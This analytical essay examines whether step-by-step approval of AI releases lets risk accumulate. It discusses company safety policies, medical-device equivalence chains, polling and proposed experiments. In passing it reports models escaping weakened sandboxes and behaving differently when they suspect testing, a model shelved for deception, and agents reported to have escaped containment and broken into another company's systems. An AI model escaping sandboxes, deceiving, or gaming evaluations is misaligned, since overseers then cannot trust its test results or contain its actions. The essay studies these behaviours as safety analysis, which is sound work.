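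In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reached different answers depending on whether it was judging a model or its overall pace. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, described the model's effect on research speed as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed that model "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 and reported no sustained doubling due to AI. On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet that threshold either. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on expected models and its "overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

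Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about where research is heading. But a threshold for the pace of progress makes more sense applied to a company than to a single model. Each new model can be in line with the current trend while the trend gets steeper, so a reviewer who asked only about the latest model might never find the one that doubled the pace.

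Outside researchers had reached that conclusion slightly earlier. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that even the July models had crossed it, though they agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

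METR's baseline differs slightly from Anthropic's, since AI may already have been helping by October 2025. If it was, the comparison understates the acceleration. The range is also too wide to show whether progress has doubled. AP (2026) reported the finding as a comparison with "a year ago", which is easier to follow but will refer to a different date next year. Outsiders can't redo the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

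When a model crosses the threshold, any heavily redacted risk report that covers it must have an outside review, and Anthropic's promises about competitors become relevant. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

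### Marginal risk and the competition

A company that assesses the marginal risk of a new system usually includes other companies' systems in the baseline, so the baseline changes whenever a rival releases a system. Anthropic, for example, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are "relatively lower" given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

A good argument for measuring risk this way is that a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what its decision will change. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding this one protects nobody. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote in its policy that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

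A risk can be large even when no company adds much to it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and having at least one of them on the market raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. The first release adds 3 points and the other four add nothing. Once all five are out, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model wouldn't lower the risk, but a government that withdrew all five would remove the whole 3 points.

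So the same test can be right for a company and wrong for a regulator. The test also leaves the first company to justify the entire risk. Anthropic has promised that if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon develop a comparably dangerous model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. When several companies are about to release similar models, none may be far enough ahead for such a promise to apply.

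Anthropic's second promise applies if every relevant competitor can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protection, and delay if it can't. In the intermediate case, where at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards, Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause, but it doesn't commit to one.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It would also "still keep safeguards at a level more protective".

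The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival, but not to just above that level. The condition on overall risk is stronger, though much depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. If OpenAI adjusted its safeguards five times and compared the risk each time only with the risk after the previous adjustment, five increases too small to be meaningful could add up to one that was. Comparing the risk each time with the risk under the April 2025 safeguards would avoid this.

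Anthropic has set some limits on its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of the board, must approve the risk report. Normally, only the chief executive and one other officer need to approve it. The report must compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if it adds little to the total risk. Readers of such a report should be able to see estimates, or at least judgements, of both the marginal and the absolute risk.

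These clauses differ considerably from the original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Holden Karnofsky, defending the February 2026 rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been free to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

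The policy has gone through nine versions, five of them in 2026. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most new versions that shows the changes from the previous one, and it called several of these changes minor. Someone who read only those copies could lose track of how far the text had moved from the original. But the biggest change came in a single step, which Anthropic openly called a comprehensive rewrite. It also keeps all the old versions online, where anyone can compare them.

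### Models that resemble an assessed model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lets a company skip certain steps for a risk, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" with respect to that risk than a suitable earlier reference model. The company has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

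This spares companies from needlessly repeating months of testing when, for example, they make a model slightly cheaper to run. Because it restricts higher scores, the rule is also much stricter than one that allows each model to be a little more dangerous than the last.

Whether such a rule lets a large change through depends on its margin and on whether a model that passed by comparison can then serve as the reference for the next. In the earlier example of a test with an error of half a point, ten successive rises of 0.4 points could each pass as negligible, although they add up to 4 points. The Code limits the choice of reference by requiring that the model has been through the full process of risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. If companies keep comparing new models with the same reference model, the 4-point gap will show up.

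### Medical devices cleared as equivalent

Since 1976, American law has allowed companies to sell many kinds of medical device without proving directly that they are safe and effective. A company must instead persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device.

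*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one of these chains back from the ASR XL, an artificial hip that DePuy began selling in the United States in 2005 without first having to test it in a clinical trial. The chain includes 95 devices and spans more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after British registry data indicated that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

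Each comparison along such a chain can be reasonable even when the last device is not close enough to the first to count as equivalent. If every device fails 2% more often than its predicate, a reviewer may well accept each one as equivalent. After twenty steps, though, the failure rate will be almost 50% higher than at the start (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49).

The hip implant case shows that a long record of approvals can contain very little direct evidence about the latest product. But one faulty implant doesn't prove that the system fails in general. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year by this route, and without it, manufacturers would have to run trials for trivial changes to a syringe.

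The FDA has also cleared AI-based medical devices by comparing them with earlier devices, known as predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped these predicates and found that more than a third of the AI-based devices descended from devices without AI. An AI tool that reads scans may do the same job as the older software it was compared with, but it can fail in different ways, which a comparison of intended uses won't necessarily reveal.

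AI companies use a similar argument when they treat experience with earlier models as evidence about a new one. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The argument has some force because the models come from similar training. It is weakest if a new model differs suddenly from its predecessors, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. Unlike DePuy, Anthropic also offers direct evidence, including tests of the current models' behaviour.

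### Mythos 5.2 beside its predecessors

The November report on Mythos 5.2 contains many such tests, and Anthropic mostly presents the results next to those of earlier models. One test measured how often a model used credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that the testers had deliberately weakened. The third column below gives the rates reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The last column, from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), gives the share of audit transcripts in which tools for reading a model's internal activity indicated that the model thought it was being tested and acted differently as a result.

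| Model | Released in 2026 | Went outside the sandbox | Acted on a belief that it was being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | July | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 behaves almost the same in the sandbox as Opus 5.5, but it breaks out less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. The older baseline makes the new model look better, so a company that wanted to flatter its product would choose that one. Neither comparison shows whether a 3.1% breakout rate is low enough, which depends on how often the model gets such a chance in real use and what it could do with it.

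The last column makes the sandbox figures harder to interpret. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects it is being tested, its misbehaviour rate can fall without its behaviour improving elsewhere. The figures in that column rose by 3, 1 and 7 points from one model to the next, or 11 in total. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The test may not work equally well on any two models being compared, which would make the comparison unfair.

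The number of incidents can also grow while the rate of misbehavior falls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* drew attention to Anthropic's admission that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment risk. This is possible because people give a more capable model harder tasks and more access. A model that misbehaves on 39% of 100 occasions causes 39 incidents, while one that misbehaves on 3.1% of 2,000 occasions causes 62, each of which could be more serious.

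Anthropic judged the biology results against a fixed threshold, but the threshold had no number attached. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but remarked that "the frog continues to boil" and asked what kind of number would have crossed the threshold.

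Anthropic's fixed baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Anthropic has not specified how large the difference from that world must be, which is a serious weakness. Reviewers have to decide that each time with the previous model's figure in front of them, so in practice the fixed baseline may work much like a moving one.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A company standard can stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

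GPT-6.1 Astra would have been one more step in a long series, and the commercial pressure to release it must have been considerable. OpenAI's decision not to release it is therefore good evidence that companies don't approve every step automatically. It is weaker evidence for fixed baselines, because the public reports don't include the standard OpenAI used. OpenAI may have set a maximum rate of deception for all models, or it may have required the new model to be no more deceptive than the last one.

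The second kind of rule has a moving baseline and could still have stopped the release. If it is applied without any tolerance, it prevents a gradual decline, because no model may be worse than its predecessor. The standard becomes stricter whenever a model is better than the last one. But if the first model was already too deceptive, the rule would allow every later model to be just as deceptive.

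## Does step-by-step judgement let AI risk build up?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can refuse a single step. The steps that companies do approve could still add up to more risk than anyone would have accepted at the start. The argument that this is happening has five premises:

1. Companies deploy AI in many small steps.
2. The people who decide on a step compare it with the last one.
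3. The comparison makes them discount the risk that the step adds.
4. The discounted risks add up to a total that these people would have refused if they had faced it all at once.
5. Nothing else restores the comparison with the starting point.

Premises 1 and 2 are partly true. Most of the steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index were small. But a small step in ability can be a large step in risk, for example if a company lets a model it already sells send emails and run programs without asking permission. Decision-makers can also use more than one comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI measure some dangers against baselines from 2023 or 2021, although Anthropic mostly reports a new model's test results next to its predecessors'.

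Comparing each step with the last would do no harm if people valued every step correctly, because the values would add up to the right total. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3.

### Why people might discount the added risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed one explanation from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When people repeatedly break a safety norm and nothing goes wrong, they come to see the practice as normal. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable. By the night before the launch, those who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies.

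Boeing's 737 MAX is another of their cases. Its MCAS software, which could push the plane's nose down, began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gave it more authority during development and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both planes crashed.

Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of AI released without a catastrophe likewise makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They contrast this with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers knowingly trade safety for profit. The people who approved the Challenger launch, by contrast, sincerely believed it was safe.

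Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with thorough public records, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also say that treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety is logically invalid, which is too strong. Suppose an engineer thinks every release carries the same risk of catastrophe, equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After ten releases without a catastrophe, she should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 28%. If the two possible risks were 0.1% and 1%, the same record should lower it only to 48%. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against frequent disasters but almost no evidence against rare ones, and they are even weaker evidence if the next model differs greatly from the earlier ones.

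It is reasonable for people to relax somewhat after a run of safe releases, because they have learned something from it, but they go wrong when they infer too much from a short record.

### Why findings about money transfer imperfectly

Most of the experiments on moving reference points used money, usually share prices. An investor whose share falls by $6 can see the loss. But if the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe rises from 1% to 2%, people feel no loss that they could get used to.

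Prospect theory does cover probabilities, through another formula in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. It gives a possible loss with probability p a weight of

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

In the earlier example, ten releases each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. The rise from 0 to 0.4% adds a weight of about 0.022, while the rise from 3.6% to 4% adds about 0.006. Even someone who knew the running total exactly could care less than a third as much about the last release as about the first.

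In this formula, a moving baseline would make her too worried rather than too relaxed. If she treated every release as a fresh rise from zero, the ten weights would add up to about 0.22, compared with 0.10 for a single rise to 4%. But the formula comes from bets with stated odds, and nobody can state the odds of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

People seem to adapt more slowly to losses than to gains in share prices. If the same is true of losses in general, people should keep noticing a harm they experience, such as a lost job or a leaked medical record, for longer than a gain of similar size. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for risks that have no noticeable effects until the disaster happens.

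### How small harms could become a catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes suddenly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

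Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war. Society might have survived any of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to fix.

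Such harms interact, so the total harm can grow much faster than the number of steps. Suppose a society has five independent safeguards, each of which contains a major shock nine times out of ten. A shock then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. Each safeguard the society loses makes an uncontained shock ten times as likely.

| Safeguards left | Chance that a shock causes a collapse | Risk added by the latest loss |
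|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | – |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.009 points |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| 2 | 1% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 10% | 9 points |

In this example, a reviewer who looked only at the latest loss would see almost nothing at first, but she could hardly miss the loss of 9 points at the end. Judging step by step, she would notice the danger late, when rebuilding the lost safeguards might take years.

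Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. Her second reply is less convincing, because a regulator can't watch for a critical threshold without some idea of where it lies, and she leaves that question to others.

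Her scenario is also in tension with the psychological argument. People would feel most of the harms in it, and they would notice if their country had lost 40% of its jobs. If the country did nothing, a moving baseline probably wouldn't be the reason.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described what they called gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises it as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This can happen without any AI system seizing control, as AI systems replace people in work and economic decisions, produce much of what people read and watch, and eventually run a government that leaves little room for democratic participation.

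Kulveit and colleagues' account supports the claim that small steps can lead to an outcome people would have refused (premise 4), but it doesn't require anyone to misjudge a step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that the process might begin with teams of people and AI outcompeting people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. A law firm could see this drawback clearly and still adopt AI to keep its clients.

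Jedlička thinks events are unlikely to unfold as either account describes, because both include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and film and television writers have gone on strike for rules on how AI is used.

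This is a serious objection to the idea that nothing restores the earlier comparison (premise 5), but Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account do resist surveillance, although governments respond by increasing it. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

It is also unclear why everyone would lose influence, rather than most people losing it to a few. A company run by AI would still have shareholders, who would want its profits and could ask their own AI systems to check on the managers. Small steps might therefore concentrate power among those shareholders, an outcome most people would also have refused.

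### The case for small steps

OpenAI has long defended small steps as the safer way to introduce AI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adjust the economy and write regulations. Moving gradually would also let people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI, so it treated weak systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

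The argument about information is strong, because a flaw that users discover in a weak model will usually do less damage than the same flaw in a powerful one. But OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so a good record with earlier models is only limited evidence about later ones.

The claim about time is weaker, because the time available depends on how much AI improves in a year, not on the size of each step. Since the first reasoning models arrived, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a law that took two years to pass would come into force when the best models were about 28 points ahead of those that prompted it, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Splitting the same progress into twice as many releases would give legislators more releases to examine but no more time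 to pass a law.

OpenAI wants to "give society time to adapt to changes", by which it means adaptations such as new rules and new kinds of work. But people's reference points can also move in that time, and a legislator who has got used to the last model may feel less need to write new rules. Small steps help if institutions respond before people lose interest.

Critics have also questioned whether companies fix problems before the public encounters them. Fortune (2025) quoted one who called OpenAI's approach reckless experimentation. Another critic, Robert Trager, told the magazine that OpenAI hadn't shown its new safety standards to be better than its earlier ones. He was asking for a comparison with a fixed baseline. OpenAI could make that comparison and still deploy iteratively, by releasing models in small steps and measuring each one from the same starting point.

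### Have people got used to AI?

If people got used to AI, public concern should fade between releases. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows how American adults say they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
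| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became widely known. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the small changes since 2023 could be due to chance. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and now outnumber them by more than five to one (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Pew worded the question differently in 2021, so the comparison with that year is slightly less certain.

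Concern stayed level from 2023 to 2026, which is hard to interpret. It should have kept rising as the models improved if people judged AI from a fixed baseline, and fallen back if they had got used to it completely. The simple updating rule predicts a plateau when change is steady, because the gap between the present and the reference point stops growing. But progress sped up during those years, so the gap should have widened and concern should have risen. The question also doesn't measure intensity, so someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

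Gallup (2026) found more movement, with the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rising to 39% in 2026. The fall might reflect people getting used to AI, but it didn't last.

A single event may change public opinion less than one would expect. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In July, as Barkett and colleagues recount, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share expecting more harm than good was 53% in September, after widespread warnings about rogue agents. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Without an earlier result for the same question, nobody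 can tell whether the agents caused that concern.

Many people also object to the speed of change. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of Americans held that view in September, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. These were different surveys, so the lower September figure doesn't show a decline. Neither result shows that people remember where AI started, because a person with a moving baseline would still notice rapid change.

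Other differences point to causes besides adaptation. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's rising concern to jobs. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, a gap that getting used to AI wouldn't produce by itself.

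### A bill and a forecast

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closer to judging the whole series of steps. It hasn't become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. A ban defined by such traits applies to a system however small an advance it is on the one before. Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, which is a risk with any fixed limit if legislators set it after the technology has moved on.

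In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the revision, even the author with the shortest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecasts concern the whole path of AI development, but new evidence about its current speed prompted the change.

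Both the bill and the forecasts concern the future. Someone who has forgotten what AI could do in 2021 can still refuse the next step because of where the steps seem to be leading. Kőszegi and Rabin's result about foreseen steps suggests that she can weigh the total change properly even if no single release surprises her.

Premise 5 is therefore false as it stands, since polls, bills and forecasts all draw attention to more than the latest release. A weaker version may be true, because the people who are worried aren't usually the people who decide. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. Asked what companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found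 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most people seem to want something between the current series of releases and none at all.

### Competition, profit and disagreement

Companies might keep releasing models even if their managers saw the total risk accurately. Suppose a release earns a company 1 unit of profit and adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost society 1,000 units, of which the company would bear 10. The expected cost is 4 units for society but only 0.04 for the company, so the company goes ahead. Ten such releases would earn it 10 units at an expected cost to itself of 0.4, so it would still approve them all if its managers judged them together.

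Competition makes refusal even less attractive, and Anthropic and OpenAI both make allowances for rivals' releases in their safety policies. When these companies explain why they might accept more risk, they cite their rivals, not how little the latest model adds. These explanations may be self-serving, but they are direct evidence that competition matters, and there is no comparable evidence for a moving baseline.

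People also disagree about the risk. Jedlička notes that prominent AI researchers range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Someone who thinks each release adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the yearly risk can knowingly accept ten of them. Jedlička also points out that financial interests can bias people's opinions, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on profit.

Competition and profit explain the AI companies' behaviour better than a moving baseline does. Step-by-step judgement could matter more among the people who might restrain those companies. A regulator or voter earns nothing from a release, so she has less reason to ignore the accumulated risk if somebody shows it to her. If she never sees it, she may intervene much later than she would have wanted.

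### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by giving safety staff, regulators and legislators' advisers a file on the same fictional new model. A random half would see the model compared only with its predecessor. The others would also see it compared with the best model of 2023. Half of each group would decide for a single company with several rivals, and half would decide for all companies at once. Everyone would estimate the risk and then approve or reject the release.

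| Main cause of approvals | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Moving baseline | Reviewers who see the 2023 model estimate a higher risk and approve less often |
| Competition | Reviewers who decide for all companies approve less often, with the same estimates of risk |
| Profit | Company staff approve more often than outsiders who estimate the same risk |
| Disagreement | Approvals follow each reviewer's estimate, and the other differences have little effect |

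The test for profit is the weakest because researchers can't randomly assign people to work for AI companies. Reviewers might also take the 2023 comparison as a hint that they should worry, much as Graeber and Enke's participants treated other people's numbers as hints. To check for this, another group could see an equally detailed comparison of something irrelevant to risk, such as price.

Nobody can get used to a series of changes by reading one file, so a second experiment should last longer and use real money. Groups of five people would each start with $20, and one member would decide each week for twelve weeks whether to approve a "release". Each approval would pay every member 40 cents and add 3 percentage points to the chance that they all lose their $20 at the end. The added risk would cost each member an expected 60 cents, more than the approval pays. Approving all twelve releases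 would earn each member $4.80 but create a 36% chance of losing $20. Other groups would make a single decision about all twelve releases together.

Half of the weekly deciders would see only the risk added by the latest release, and the other half would also see the total risk. If people reject the package but approve the steps, and stop approving them when shown the total, then discounting the added risk can lead people to an outcome they would have refused. The researchers could add a rival by having a computer make most of the refused releases anyway, with the same risk to the group but no payment. Refusing would then cost each member 40 cents and usually protect nobody. If showing the total no longer reduced approvals in that version, a fixed baseline would do little to slow companies racing each other, though it could still help a regulator with authority over all of them.
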